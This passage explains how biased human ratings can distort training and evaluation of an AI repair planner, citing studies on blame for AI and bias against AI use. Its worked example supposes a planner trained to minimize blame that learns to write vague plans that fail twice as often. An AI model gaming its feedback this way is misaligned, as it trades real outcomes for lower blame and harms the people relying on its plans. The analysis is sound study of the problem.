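A developer who can't run a trial might ask users how much a plan helped or hurt, and train the planner on their answers. It would do no harm if users underrated every plan by the same amount, but a bias that depends on how the plan is written will change what the planner learns.

In Carro and Lagnado's swapped versions, blame for the AI fell from 57 to 25 when the AI left the choice of method to the human. Suppose supervisors judged repair plans in the same way. If detailed plans failed on 20 of every 100 jobs and vague ones on 40, the planner would receive $20 \times 57 = 1{,}140$ points of blame for the detailed plans and $40 \times 25 = 1{,}000$ for the vague ones. A planner trained to minimize blame would therefore learn to write vague plans, even though they leave twice as many machines broken.

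Ratings can also distort a comparison between an AI planner and a human one if raters give the AI lower marks for the same work. To avoid this, the firm can hide who wrote each plan, as Si and colleagues did in their trial of research ideas. Hiding the AI's role is harder when raters judge how well a technician works with the AI, because they have to know that the technician used it.

Paying raters to be accurate may not be enough to remove such a bias. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers saw other workers' past accuracy and use of AI, and earned more if they correctly predicted who would do well on the next job. They still gave lower ratings to those who had relied more on AI. Workers also expected managers to penalize them for relying on AI, and did so less when managers could see their AI use. If technicians did the same, they would reject good plans to protect their own ratings,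 and the planner's success rate would fall even though its plans were no worse.
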